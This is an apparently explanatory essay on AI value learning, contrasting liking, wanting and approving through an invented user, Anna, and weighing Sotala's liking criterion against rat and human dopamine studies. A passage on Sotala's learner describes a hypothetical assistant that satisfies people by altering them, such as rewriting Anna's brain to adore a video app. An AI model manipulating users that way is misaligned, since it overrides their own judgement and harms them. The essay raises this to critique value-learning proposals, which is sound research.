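# Should AI value learning aim at what people like, or also at what they want?

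## What is value learning, and how does liking differ from wanting?

Value learning is the project of building AI systems that infer what people value and act on it, instead of giving those systems a fixed goal. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and researchers have written about it since the early 2010s. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure a thing gives, from wanting, the pull to get it. People feel drawn to things that give them no pleasure, and take pleasure in things they rarely get round to. Approving of a thing is different again, since people do some things only because they judge them right. A value learning system has to learn from one or more of these, and the choice can change what the system does for people.

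### Why infer values at all

The case for inferring values starts with how badly people specify goals. In *The Value Learning Problem* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, January 2015), Nate Soares points out that a machine follows its program, which may not match what its programmers intended. His opening example is a superintelligent system told to cure cancer by finding a process that eliminates cancerous cells from a human body. The people who set this task also care how the system gets its laboratories and test subjects, and about many other things they didn't think to mention. A longer list of instructions helps only with the problems they foresee. Soares therefore looks at ways for a system to learn what to value, either from labelled examples or by modelling its operators' preferences and acting on the model.

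*Superintelligence 21*, a set of discussion notes on value learning, illustrates the same idea with the more everyday example of wanting to help a friend without knowing what she needs. The helper has an aim from the start, though she can't yet describe it in detail. She acts on her best guess while she keeps learning what her friend needs.

The case for value learning does not depend on superintelligence. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) makes it for any software to which people hand over some of their choices. Preferences in a complicated domain are hard to specify formally, so it makes sense for the software to learn them, as software already learns other things that programmers find hard to write out by hand. But learning requires an assumption about how a person's preferences show up in what the system observes. The simplest is that people plan perfectly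 for what they prefer, so that they value most what they choose most. In the paper's experiments, people judging someone's preferences from that person's behavior instead made allowances for imperfect planning.

### What "learn what people prefer" leaves open

Two techniques dominate practical work on value learning. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system watches a person and looks for the goal that best explains their actions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for chatbots, people pick the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. Both techniques rely on what economists call revealed preference, a preference inferred from a person's choices. The inference works only if people are reasonably good at getting what they are after. *Machine Theory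 of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) notes that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts effectively to achieve what they want.

Few researchers say what they mean by values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. The 82% may be inflated, because the team drew its sample from papers that cite four well-known works on training models from human feedback, where one would expect preferences to turn up a lot. The 79% is also uncertain, because the annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value at all. Even after a generous correction, though, preference would still be the field's default.

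*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes the standard concept of preference as a black box that takes in the state of the person and the world and outputs a decision between options, without modeling what happens in between. Economists have built useful models this way, but the omission is a serious gap for a value learner. One customer buys a cake for the pleasure of eating it, another because he can't resist buying one when he passes a bakery, and a third because she promised to bring one to a party, but the sales record is the same for all three.

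### Liking, wanting and approving

An invented example illustrates the differences. Anna scrolls through a video app every night but does not enjoy it. She enjoys playing the piano but seldom sits down to play. She also visits a sick friend because she thinks it is right, though she neither enjoys the visits nor feels drawn to them.

*Liking* is the pleasure reaction to something when one has it, such as sweetness on the tongue or, for Anna, the sound of a chord coming out well. In the technical sense it can occur without awareness, so Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, puts the word in quotation marks when he means the underlying reaction. Berridge is the University of Michigan psychologist whose laboratory first separated liking from wanting, in experiments on rats. Peter Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*,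 explains that the quotation marks distinguish a fairly precise quantity from the vaguer everyday word and from what people report when asked. *Enjoyment* is the narrower term for liking that the person consciously feels.

*Wanting*, also called incentive salience, is the motivational pull towards something. Cues such as the phone lying face up on Anna's table often trigger it, and it too can occur without awareness. *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders*, a recent review, separates wanting from anticipatory pleasure, the conscious expectation that something will feel good, because wanting can occur without that expectation.

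Wanting in this sense is quite different from what the verb "to want" ordinarily means. The word for the ordinary sense is *desire*, a conscious aim or wish that may involve liking, wanting, both or neither. In Berridge's view, incentive salience normally makes people's conscious desires more urgent, but the two can occur separately. Anna sincerely wishes she played the piano more, but there is hardly any wanting behind this desire, which is roughly why the piano stays closed. When her hand goes to the phone, there is wanting but no particular desire. Her plan to see her friend on Thursday is a desire that involves neither liking nor wanting.

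*Approving* means judging, on reflection, that something is worth doing or fits the person one aims to be. Only the person's own judgement counts, not an onlooker's opinion of how Anna ought to spend her evenings. Approving is often a preference about one's other preferences, which philosophers call a second-order preference. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on recommendation algorithms, quotes the example of somebody who falls for headlines about what a 1990s celebrity looks like now, but would prefer not to be the kind of person who does.

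*Affect* is the pleasant or unpleasant quality of a feeling. Enjoyment has pleasant affect and dread has unpleasant affect. The thought of something can also have affect before one experiences it. For example, Anna's spirits sink a little when she thinks about Thursday. That feeling is separate from whatever she will feel at the bedside and from any pull she has towards going or staying at home.

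Her three activities then come out like this.

| Activity | Liking | Wanting | Approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrolling the video app | No | Yes | No |
| Playing the piano | Yes | Hardly any | No strong view |
| Visiting the sick friend | No | No | Yes |

The table simplifies real life. Some of the videos presumably make Anna laugh, and most people who play the piano think it a good way to spend an hour. The example in the first row also has to stipulate that Anna has no liking reaction. Liking can occur without awareness, so the fact that she feels no enjoyment does not strictly prove that there is none.

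*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of social media users aged 18 to 24, cites earlier research in which users often engaged with content they did not consciously value, including misinformation and divisive politics. These findings compare what people do with what they say they value. They are good evidence that people can want things they don't approve of, but they leave it fairly open whether the users enjoyed the content.

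### Reward, value and four kinds of utility

Two neighbouring fields use some of the same terms differently, which causes confusion. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, *reward* is the immediate signal that something has gone well or badly. The *value function* gives the total future reward to expect from a situation, so lifting a piano lid can have a high value because it makes playing possible, although it brings no reward in itself. Neither term implies that anyone feels anything.

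Economics has the word "utility". For Jeremy Bentham, in 1789, it referred to pleasure and pain. Economists gradually came to use it for the weight that an outcome has in a decision, which they infer from choices and then use to explain choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, argued that the older quantity is measurable after all and differs from the newer one. Their paper distinguishes four senses that matter here:

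- *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome carries in a choice, as the choice itself shows.
- *Predicted utility* is how good or bad a person believes the outcome will feel.
- *Experienced utility* is how good or bad it does feel while it is happening.
- *Remembered utility* is how good or bad the person afterwards judges it to have been.

They illustrate the gap with the example of a patient who has profound amnesia and owns two toasters. One works normally, but the other gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast, and he gasps and pulls back his hand. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is as likely to use one toaster as the other. An observer who saw only his choices would conclude that the toasters were equally good.

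People with ordinary memories make related mistakes. Kahneman and colleagues describe a trial with 682 patients undergoing a colonoscopy. For half of them, chosen at random, the doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination had finished. This was mildly uncomfortable but, for many, less painful than what had come just before. The extra minute added to these patients' total discomfort, yet they rated the procedure better overall. People judge a past experience mostly by its worst moment and its last one, and very little by how long it lasted. So a system that asks people afterwards how something was measures remembered utility, which can differ from what they felt at the time.

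Berridge and Aldridge (2008), in *Decision Utility, the Brain, and Pursuit of Hedonic Goals*, fit wanting and liking into this scheme by treating wanting as a form of decision utility and liking as experienced utility. They also say that all four kinds of utility usually go together in a good decision, so a value learner could ignore these distinctions much of the time without doing harm. Anna's scrolling is an exception. If she opened the app each night expecting fun and then felt let down, the error would be in her predicted utility, and she could learn from it. But after several hundred nights she expects no fun and opens it anyway, which means her decision utility has risen above her predicted utility.

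None of the four utilities covers approving. Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that their theory of how to evaluate an experience applies only where a separate value judgement has established experienced utility as a relevant standard. The theory does not apply to Anna's visits to her friend.

### Three systems for Anna

Suppose three teams build different versions of an assistant that arranges Anna's evenings based on what it has learned about her.

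The first team has the AI copy Anna's choices, so it gives her more scrolling, and she would find it hard to change this through her behaviour alone. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose deliberate side decides whether to start on an item and whose impulsive side decides how long to stay. An algorithm that maximises time spent picks the item with the most expected minutes. If a tempting video holds Anna for twenty minutes and a piano tutorial holds her for five, the algorithm recommends the tutorial only once she turns the tempting video down more than three times in four. Until then, judging by her record, she appears to love tempting videos.

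The second team has the assistant track enjoyment, perhaps by asking her at random moments how she feels. It notices that she brightens when she plays the piano, so it steers her towards that. The third team has the assistant ask her, at a quiet moment, which evenings she thinks are well spent. It follows her judgement and sends her to her friend.

Each team could sincerely say that its assistant had learned what Anna values, and more information about her would not settle which team was right. Julia Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, contrasts revealed preferences with ideal ones, the preferences people would have if they were rational and informed. Ideal preferences don't resolve Anna's case, because she knows what the app does for her, and to say what a perfectly rational Anna would prefer, one already needs a view on how much her pleasure should count against her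 sense of what is right. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, face the same difficulty. They divide the mind into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values, and say it is unclear which layer should have authority. In 2016, Sotala leaned towards values that involve liking, but offered that as a conjecture. It remains unclear which the system should learn from when what Anna likes, what she wants and what she approves of would lead to three different evenings.

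## What is the argument for learning only the values that involve liking?

Sotala makes the case for liking in a few sentences halfway through his 2016 paper. His case depends on a criticism of the economist's concept of preference and on a new definition of values, so the argument has to begin with those.

### Four complaints about utility functions

Economists represent what a person values with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. Its best-known defect is that people's preferences are too inconsistent for any such function to fit them. Sotala considers this far from the most serious problem, and his four complaints are about what the function leaves out.

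Inner conflict makes it hard to infer what people value from what they want or do. Sotala gives the example of a drug addict, who may desire a drug and also desire not to desire it. Another example is Less Is More, a test of self-control for small children. A child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and knows that she will get the treats on the tray she does not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five anyway, so anyone who inferred their preferences from their pointing would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

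It ignores what the person experiences. He cites Berridge's early work on the separate brain processes behind liking and wanting, and adds that, intuitively, behaviors people both like and want should matter more than behaviors they only want.

A utility function doesn't describe how values change or how to extend old values to new situations. American law once gave a landowner everything above his plot, without limit. After the airplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1946. Sotala suspects that this felt right because landowners lost little and everybody else gained a great deal. A system that had learned the old rule without people's reasons for it could not have found that compromise. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* calls the problem of extending values to new situations the "value generalization problem" and proposes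 that an AI infer some of a person's values from her other values as well as from her behavior.

The complaint about experience, which matters most for liking, was a late addition. Sotala (2015), in *Desiderata for a model of human values*, listed the properties a good definition should have. The list covers conflict, change and generalization but doesn't mention liking or wanting. Neither do the eight criteria he uses to grade his own framework at the end of the 2016 paper. He added that evaluation at a reviewer's request and took most of the criteria from the earlier list, which may fully explain the omission. Still, he never checks the framework against the complaint that led him to liking.

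The complaint is also narrower than an objection to utility functions in general. The preference function he describes can include a person's feelings among its inputs, but it doesn't show which inputs make an outcome good for her and which merely make her choose it.

### Values as concepts that carry a feeling

Sotala starts his own definition from evolution. Natural selection favors animals that leave many descendants, but an animal can't observe its own lifetime fitness, so it can't learn to maximize it directly. It can only learn from signals such as pain and hunger. He borrows the idea of an optimal reward function, the one that would give an animal the highest expected fitness across the environments it might face. Evolution should push species towards that function, so people should find rewarding the kinds of things that helped their ancestors.

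These rewards can be subtle. In one simulation he cites, agents could do nothing to improve their fitness during the first half of their lives. The best reward function rewarded simple "childhood" behaviors that they would later need as parts of more complicated ones. He thinks this explains why people enjoy play and curiosity for their own sake.

The value function also takes future rewards into account. Suppose one situation brings a reward and four others each lead to it in a single step. An animal that learns well should group the four under one concept, close to its concept of the rewarding situation. Sotala found support for this in the AI agent with which DeepMind matched professional games testers on 49 Atari games in 2015. The agent's internal representation of Space Invaders placed screens with similar expected scores close together even when they looked different, and placed similar-looking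 screens further apart when their expected scores differed.

Sotala therefore defines human values as "concepts which abstract over situations in which we've previously received rewards". People come to value those concepts, and the situations that go with them, for their own sake. For Anna, music could be such a concept. Perhaps she first valued it because a teacher praised her, and she no longer needs the praise. Sotala separates intrinsic values like this, which survive the loss of the original reward, from instrumental ones, which lose their appeal without it.

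He then suggests that the brain may encode at least part of the value function in the affect that comes with concepts, their "affective gloss." He cites a study in which the feelings that went with high-school students' mental images of health-related behaviors predicted how much they engaged in those behaviors. In a survey of American adults, feelings about nuclear power predicted support for it independently of people's general worldview.

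Affect also changes in the way a value function should. People walking alone at night may find a familiar route unpleasant, and rats short of salt come to like and want a taste they normally avoid. Affect spreads from one situation to those before it, much as learning algorithms pass value back. For example, someone afraid of snakes turns down a trip to the zoo, then grows anxious about any occasion on which somebody might suggest going.

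This evidence is uneven. The Atari agent supports the claim about concepts, but it is not evidence about affect, because its designers gave it a way to estimate future reward and no feelings. The two surveys show that feelings accompany choices, but they would also do so if some people's feelings had simply come to match what they already did. In nearly all the human cases, the feeling is anticipatory affect, which comes with the thought of the thing, whereas liking is the pleasure of actually having it.

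### The choice of liking

At this point Sotala concedes a difficulty. People can want things without liking them, and the reverse, so affect may not contain the whole value function. He decides to focus mainly on affect regardless, and gives his reasons in two sentences. Written out as steps, they come to this:

1. Liking and wanting are separable: a person can have either without the other.
2. The values that truly matter to people involve liking.
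3. Wanting without liking resembles an undesired compulsion.
4. So a value learner should aim at the values that have a liking component.

The rule in step 4 is the liking criterion. Sotala gives evidence only for step 1. He cites a 1996 review in which Berridge reports that some interventions suppress wanting without affecting liking, while others suppress liking without affecting wanting. Sotala presents step 2 as an intuition. He cites nothing for step 3 and suggests only tentatively that values with wanting but no liking "might be closer to behaviors such as undesired compulsions". He calls the choice "only a preliminary conjecture" that needs further investigation.

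Step 1 establishes only that there is a choice to make, since if liking and wanting always went together, a system that tracked one would also track the other. Step 2, taken strictly, is nearly the conclusion, so a skeptic would want a reason to believe it. The only reason given is the comparison with compulsion in step 3. That comparison is a reason to distrust some cases of wanting without liking, but not to think that every case is like compulsion, and "might be closer to" is a much weaker claim than that.

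The comparison is also incomplete. Sotala weighs values that involve liking against values that involve wanting without liking, but people also care about some things that involve neither, which they do only because they believe they are right. The liking criterion excludes these things, although the argument gives no reason to.

Sotala's reliance on an intuition is not in itself a mistake. *What AI Safety Researchers Have Written About the Nature of Human Values*, Turchin and Denkenberger's review of 22 authors up to early 2019, describes a result by Stuart Armstrong. A person's behavior reflects both what she is after and how well she pursues it, and an observer can't separate the two from behavior alone. The observer also needs what Armstrong calls a normative assumption, a decision about which part of human motivation counts for more. Armstrong suggests that feelings of regret reveal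 what people were really after. Luke Muehlhauser would build on the brain's planning system and leave out its habits and reflexes. Sotala's assumption is liking, so the question for step 2 is whether liking is a better assumption than its rivals. Turchin and Denkenberger object that someone might regret every choice she made, which would make her regrets uninformative. Liking has the same weakness with a person who enjoys nothing.

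Readers could easily miss that Sotala had made an assumption here. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of his work, describes people as both enjoying and desiring whatever is highly rewarding, and doesn't mention cases where they do one without the other. Turchin and Denkenberger list his four complaints and quote his definition, but leave out his choice of liking over wanting.

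*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, describes a later theory by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner that resembles Sotala's account of how values form. When a person sees her friend smile, her brain's reward center activates, and the thoughts that led up to the smile gain influence over what she does on similar occasions. Pope and Turner call each such influence a shard and say that her values consist of these shards. A shard need not be pleasant to act on, so Anna's pull towards the video app, which many small rewards presumably built up, would count fully as one of her values.

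### A filter, a weight, or pleasure itself

"Aim at what people like" can mean several things. A system could use liking as a *filter*, so that a value counts only if it involves liking. It could use liking as a *weight*, so that everything a person pursues counts for something, and counts for more if she likes it. Or it could have a *hedonic target* and try to increase pleasant feeling itself, by whatever means.

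Suppose a pill gave Anna exactly the pleasure she gets from the piano. An assistant with a hedonic target has no reason to prefer the piano, and will probably recommend the pill if it is less trouble. An assistant that uses liking as a filter has learned that Anna values playing music, which the pill doesn't provide. This assistant would also ignore her scrolling entirely, whereas one that uses liking as a weight would give it a little importance, which might add up over several hundred nights.

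Sotala holds something like the filter view. He writes about values that "involve" a liking component, so the system would still learn values, but only those that include liking. Making pleasure itself the target would fit badly with the rest of his paper, because he holds that people value their concepts for their own sake, even after the original reward has gone. He also wants any definition of values to cover abstract ones such as autonomy and freedom from manipulation, and a system that only increased pleasure could override both.

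His proposal also contains traces of the other two ideas. He says that behaviors people both like and want should be "more important" than those they only want, which describes a weight, and his decision to focus "mainly" on affect may describe one too. One part of his proposed system leans towards the hedonic target. When the system is unsure about some future, it estimates how much reward the person would receive from living in it and uses this to predict how she would come to value it. He means this as a forecast of her values, but in these uncertain cases the system would rate any sufficiently pleasant life highly.

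### What happens to Anna's evenings

The filter removes scrolling, which Anna does every night without pleasure. It keeps the piano, although she rarely feels drawn to it and plays so little that an observer of her behavior would barely notice. On these two activities, the liking criterion does better than revealed preference and matches what Anna herself would probably say.

The criterion also excludes the visits to her sick friend. She doesn't enjoy them, so an assistant that followed the criterion would have no reason to keep Thursday free. The visits are the only one of the three activities that she does because she has thought about it and judged it right.

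Sotala has a possible reply, because his framework covers more of morality than the word "liking" suggests. He adopts the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that most moral judgments are quick intuitions, which come with a feeling of good or bad. Anna's conviction that she ought to go would then make the idea of visiting feel pleasant, even if the visits themselves are grim. Similarly, he suggests that the addict's wish to quit could be negative affect around the concept of being a drug user, or positive affect around the concept of quitting.

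This wider test counts being a loyal friend among Anna's values again, but it is no longer a test of liking. Sotala refers to "the affective ('liking') component" as if the two words meant the same thing, yet Anna's feeling about being a loyal friend is a feeling about a thought. If pleasant thoughts are enough to make something a value, the test also admits some of what Sotala wanted to exclude. Anna no longer expects any fun from the app, but a newer user might look forward to scrolling every evening and feel let down every time. The wider test would count scrolling among that user's values, because the thought of it is pleasant even though the scrolling isn't.

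### The learner

Sotala only outlines the system. It would first find out what rewards a particular person. His candidates include food, pain, the pleasant and unpleasant side of emotions, moral intuitions, and perhaps the needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness that some psychologists consider universal. He thinks the AI could do much of this searching itself, given a suitable definition of a source of reward. It would then map the person's concepts and the affect attached to each, and use the map to rank outcomes, with mechanisms similar to those the brain uses to judge how appealing an option is.

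People hold contradictory values, so the map need not produce a consistent ranking. In Haidt's example, abortion may feel wrong to someone while she thinks about the fetus and right while she thinks about the woman. People in that position go back and forth until one side feels right. Sotala suggests that the system could predict where a person would settle by simulating this process with many more considerations. He admits that the result may depend on the order in which she takes up her dilemmas, so there may be no single set of values that she would eventually reach. In that case, he proposes, the system might nudge her towards whichever set is easiest to satisfy, if her present values allow it.

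The proviso matters because a system that tries to satisfy people can take the well-known shortcut of changing the people. An assistant could rewrite Anna's brain so that she adored her video app. Sotala's safeguard takes some inspiration from Paul Christiano's idea of approval-directed agents, AI systems that do what their overseer would approve of. The system judges its own actions by the same test as outcomes. If Anna would not approve of the rewriting under her present values, the system may not do it.

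So the design does include approval after all, as a veto. But the system infers what Anna would approve of from the same map of concepts and affect, so the veto is only as strong as her feelings about the idea of someone altering her. If she has never thought about it, or finds it rather appealing, the veto protects her less. If the map strictly follows the liking criterion, the veto may be very weak, since hardly anyone takes pleasure in not having their brain altered.

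### His own verdict, and his later work on craving

Sotala acknowledges that his framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions and that he has not considered the neuroscience in depth. The second gap is a weakness because the argument for liking begins from a finding in neuroscience. He reports partial success with inner conflict, the subject of his first complaint against utility functions. The framework can represent an addict's wish to quit, but it "does not fully explain" why people have such conflicts or why they act against their higher-order desires. He expects that an explanation would need separate parts of the mind, some pursuing short-term reward and others long-term reward, with the short-term parts sometimes overpowering the rest.

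This weakens the case for liking more than he acknowledges. Wanting without liking was excluded because it resembles *undesired* compulsion, and a compulsion is undesired when another part of the person objects to it. A theory that can't fully explain inner conflict can't fully explain what makes a compulsion undesired, so the main support for the liking criterion comes from outside the framework.

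Three years later, Sotala (2019) returned to inner conflict in *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind*. He argues that modeling a person as a single agent who acts on her beliefs to achieve her goals is often useful but sometimes fails. Several posts treat the mind as a collection of subagents and discuss weakness of will and ways to reconcile subagents that disagree.

In 2020 he wrote about craving in a series on Buddhist ideas that includes *From self to craving (three characteristics series)*. This seems to be the closest he has come to revisiting the choice of liking, and he did not argue for it again. He uses "craving" to mean an extra layer of motivation that chases pleasant feelings and flees unpleasant ones, often so strongly that people have trouble noticing their other motives. For example, craving can make someone with toothache unable to bear thinking about the dentist,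 so she ends up in more pain. This partly echoes the earlier suspicion of compulsion. But craving is a way of pursuing a goal, and he allowed that almost any goal, including pleasure, can come from craving, from other motives or from a mixture, so it can't serve as a test of which goals are a person's real values.

A reader objected that people can want something without enjoying it. Sotala answered that craving is directed at what is expected to feel good, and that the expectation may be wrong, though it may once have been right. This answer fits someone who still hopes the app will be fun, but not Anna, who expects no fun and opens it anyway.

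Another of Sotala's replies departs further from the 2016 paper, which treated the affect attached to a concept as part of what made it a value. A different reader had asked for a case where something other than pleasant or unpleasant feeling explains why a person values a thing. Sotala replied that these feelings look like a signal of whether some set of goals is being met, and that the machinery that produces them was always working towards deeper values, with the feeling as a by-product. If feeling is only a signal, then liking is evidence about what a person values, and a person can value something without liking it. He added that a full answer would take a complete theory of human motivation and values, which he didn't have.

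## How well does the evidence separate liking from wanting?

Experiments support only the first step of Sotala's argument, that liking and wanting are separable. Most of the original experiments used rats, and the separation holds up well for rats and sweet tastes. Later studies in people, using drugs, hand grips, pop songs and pictures of everyday objects, have had much less clear results.

### Measuring liking without relying on choice

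Experimenters traditionally judged how rewarding something was to an animal by counting lever presses, timing runs down an alley or weighing how much the animal ate. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, point out that these methods assume that animals want rewards exactly as much as they like them. A rat that stops pressing the lever may have stopped enjoying the food, or it may enjoy the food as much as ever but no longer want it enough to press. Anyone who infers people's preferences from their choices makes the same assumption.

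According to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, the alternative goes back to Steiner, who described in the early 1970s how infants' faces change with different tastes. Newborns react differently to sweet and bitter on the day of birth, before anyone has taught them how to react to food. Sweet tastes make infants lick their lips, and bitter ones make them gape. Apes and monkeys react in much the same way. Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren adapted the test to rats, which stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and gape and rub their chins when they taste quinine, a bitter drug.

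In Berridge and Robinson's version of this *taste-reactivity test*, a thin tube delivers one millilitre of liquid into the rat's mouth over a minute. A video camera films the rat's face in a mirror under the transparent floor, and the experimenters play the tape in slow motion to count its reactions, treating ordinary mouth movements as neutral. Because the rat doesn't have to press, choose or approach anything, the test measures its response to a taste already in its mouth, whether or not it would have sought that taste out.

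These reactions are partly reflexes. Rats still react to sweet and bitter after surgeons disconnect the brainstem from the rest of the brain, but their reactions no longer change with experience. An intact rat that fell ill after a sweet drink will gape the next time it tastes that drink. So a normal rat's reactions reflect more than the chemistry of the taste, although they can't show whether the rat feels anything.

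### Taking dopamine away

In the 1980s the dominant theory held that dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal each other, produces the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Robinson and Berridge (2024) write in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that they believed this too at first. They expected drugs that block dopamine to weaken rats' liking reactions to sugar, but the reactions stayed the same.

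Destroying the dopamine cells with a toxin was a harsher test. The experimenters first tried this in *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989), and the rats stopped eating but reacted normally to tastes. However, the rats had lost only 85% of their dopamine on average, and nobody had measured how much remained in the nucleus accumbens, a deep brain region important for reward. The remaining dopamine may have been enough for pleasure, or the reactions may have been reflexes that survived without it.

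The 1998 experiment addressed both objections. The team gave 28 rats the toxin and 10 others a harmless injection. Rats that have lost this much dopamine ignore food right in front of them and starve unless fed, so the team fed them through a stomach tube. They excluded every rat that started eating again, because they wanted to know whether liking remains once wanting is gone. Twelve rats refused food until the tests ended, 17 days after surgery.

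The twelve depleted rats made as many liking reactions to sugar as the healthy rats did, and more to a strong solution than to a weak one. They gaped at quinine as usual. After a new sweet drink was paired three times with an injection that makes rats ill, they turned against it just as the healthy rats did. Their reactions still responded to learning, so they can't be mere reflexes. A tranquilliser that makes food more palatable to healthy rats had the same effect on the depleted ones.

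Robinson and Berridge's 2024 review gives the dopamine loss as 98 to 99%, which is true of only some of the animals. The twelve rats lost an average of 90% in the neostriatum, the larger of the two regions measured, and 74% in the accumbens. Eight of them lost more than 98% in the neostriatum but still had about 15% left in the accumbens. Only three lost more than 99% in both, and one of those kept making liking reactions to the drink after it had made the rat ill. Three rats would be weak evidence by themselves, but if pleasure depended on dopamine, the reactions should have faded as the damage got worse, and they didn't. The eight rats with the heaviest losses in the neostriatum made more liking reactions to sugar than the healthy rats did, 5.9 on average against 3.3.

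Laboratories at first disagreed about whether dopamine blockers reduce liking. Parker and colleagues found that pimozide, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, gradually weakened rats' liking reactions to sugar and strengthened their disgust at quinine. Researchers from both sides later re-examined the data together and found that reactions in the first minute had generally not changed. After that, liking and disgust reactions faded in the same way, which suggested that the drug was slowing the rats' movements. Disgust had seemed to increase because rats on pimozide walked about less and spent more time in front of the camera, so the scorers saw more of their gapes. In 1998, Berridge and Robinson wrote that every laboratory that had studied the question agreed that dopamine blockers do not make tastes less pleasant.

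### Raising dopamine, and raising liking

If dopamine drives only wanting, extra dopamine should make animals chase a reward harder without enjoying it more. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes a test of this in mice with a mutation that leaves 70% more dopamine than usual between their nerve cells. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, the mutants left the start box sooner, paused less often, resisted distractions better and headed more directly for the goal. When the experimenters put sugar in their mouths, the mutants made no more liking reactions than ordinary mice. The mutants also learned the runway in fewer trials, which fits theories that dopamine mainly helps animals learn what to expect.

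Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in hunger, makes rats eat avidly while the current is on. Berridge and Valenstein tested an earlier suggestion that the current makes food taste better. The rats' facial reactions showed no increase in liking and, if anything, more disgust.

Other substances do raise liking. Injecting the opioid morphine into the outer part (the shell) of rats' accumbens makes them react more positively to sweet tastes. Researchers call the small sites where this works hedonic hotspots. Berridge (2009) distinguishes the places in the shell where opioids raise liking from those where they raise wanting. It also reports that endocannabinoids, the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals, can more than double the number of liking reactions.

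These experiments show that wanting can rise or fall by itself, but they show less clearly that liking can. Opioids, tranquillisers and ordinary hunger all strengthen liking reactions, and they all make animals eat more. Damage to the ventral pallidum, a region that also contains a hotspot, makes rats react to sugar with disgust and stops them eating. The evidence on wanting is enough to support Sotala's premise, since the depleted rats had liking without wanting and the stimulated rats ate more without liking the food more. But the asymmetry matters to anyone who infers liking from behavior. If people resemble rats in this respect, someone who comes to enjoy the piano more will probably play it more, but someone who starts opening an app more often may not enjoy it more.

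### Patients and drug users

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine cells, so it is the nearest human counterpart to the rat experiments. Berridge and Robinson describe a study in which patients rated sweet and salty tastes as pleasant as healthy people did, and the most intense sweet solutions as more pleasant. In later work that Robinson and Berridge review, patients gave normal ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes, even when they had become apathetic about these and other rewards. The patients were reporting conscious enjoyment, so the evidence for separating liking from wanting goes beyond facial movements.

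Studies of drug users mostly support the distinction between liking and wanting. Brauer and de Wit gave people amphetamine together with pimozide. Pimozide didn't change how much they said they liked the amphetamine, but the highest dose lowered how much they said they wanted it. Haney and colleagues gave cocaine users pergolide, which imitates dopamine, and then let them earn cocaine. The users said they wanted cocaine, alcohol and nicotine more than on a placebo, but they liked the cocaine less.

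Some findings don't fit the view that dopamine drives wanting but not liking. When cocaine users watched a video of someone preparing crack, a dopamine blocker reduced their craving and, to a lesser extent, the "high" they got from watching. Dopamine blockers dulled the euphoria of amphetamine in two of ten studies, typically at doses that were unpleasant on their own. Cocaine and amphetamine, which raise dopamine, also make people feel good.

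Berridge and Robinson answer that both drugs also act on other signalling chemicals, which may produce the pleasure. Some medicines block the reabsorption of dopamine more powerfully than cocaine does but cause no comparable high, and one of them, mazindol, reportedly makes people feel worse. This is a good reason to doubt that dopamine is enough to cause euphoria, but it doesn't show what makes cocaine euphoric. Berridge and Robinson add that ratings are people's interpretations of their own feelings and may not separate wanting from liking. That caution applies equally to the ratings that support their theory, including those of the Parkinson's patients.

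### Wanting and liking without awareness

The best evidence that these reactions can occur without awareness concerns wanting. Robinson and Berridge recount an experiment by Fischman in which cocaine users pressed buttons for infusions into a vein. On one day, one button gave salt water and the other gave a dose of cocaine too low to have a detectable effect on the heart or circulation. The users said both buttons were worthless and gave only placebo, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more often. Many insisted they were sampling the two equally. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a tiny dose of morphine that they described as a placebo, but not for a real placebo.

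Robinson and Berridge take these results to show wanting without conscious desire or conscious pleasure. That seems right, but wanting without liking is a stronger claim. If liking can also occur without awareness, the tiny doses may have caused a liking reaction that nobody could report. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against relying on what people say about their motives, but weaker evidence that wanting and liking are separate.

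The evidence for unconscious liking is more indirect. Berridge describes a study in which thirsty volunteers saw happy or angry faces flashed too quickly for them to notice. Their ratings of their own mood did not change, but those who had seen happy faces poured more of a fruit drink, drank more of it and offered to pay much more for it than volunteers who had seen neutral faces. Angry faces had the opposite effect, so the effect wasn't just general arousal. The faces made no difference to people who weren't thirsty. Berridge takes this as evidence of a pleasant or unpleasant reaction that people don't feel. But the study measured what people did about the drink, so it is more direct evidence of an unnoticed influence on wanting than of unnoticed pleasure in the taste.

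The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux rejects this approach because he holds that an emotion is a conscious feeling, and that what people say about their feelings is the best evidence for it. On his view, a rat that licks its lips has reacted, but nobody can establish that it enjoyed anything. Berridge replies that we can't be certain about other people's feelings either, and that verbal reports are often poor guides to what moves people. Both men distinguish reactions from feelings, so their disagreement doesn't affect the rat data. But it does affect what those data imply about human values, since anyone who cares about enjoyment needs more evidence than a facial reaction.

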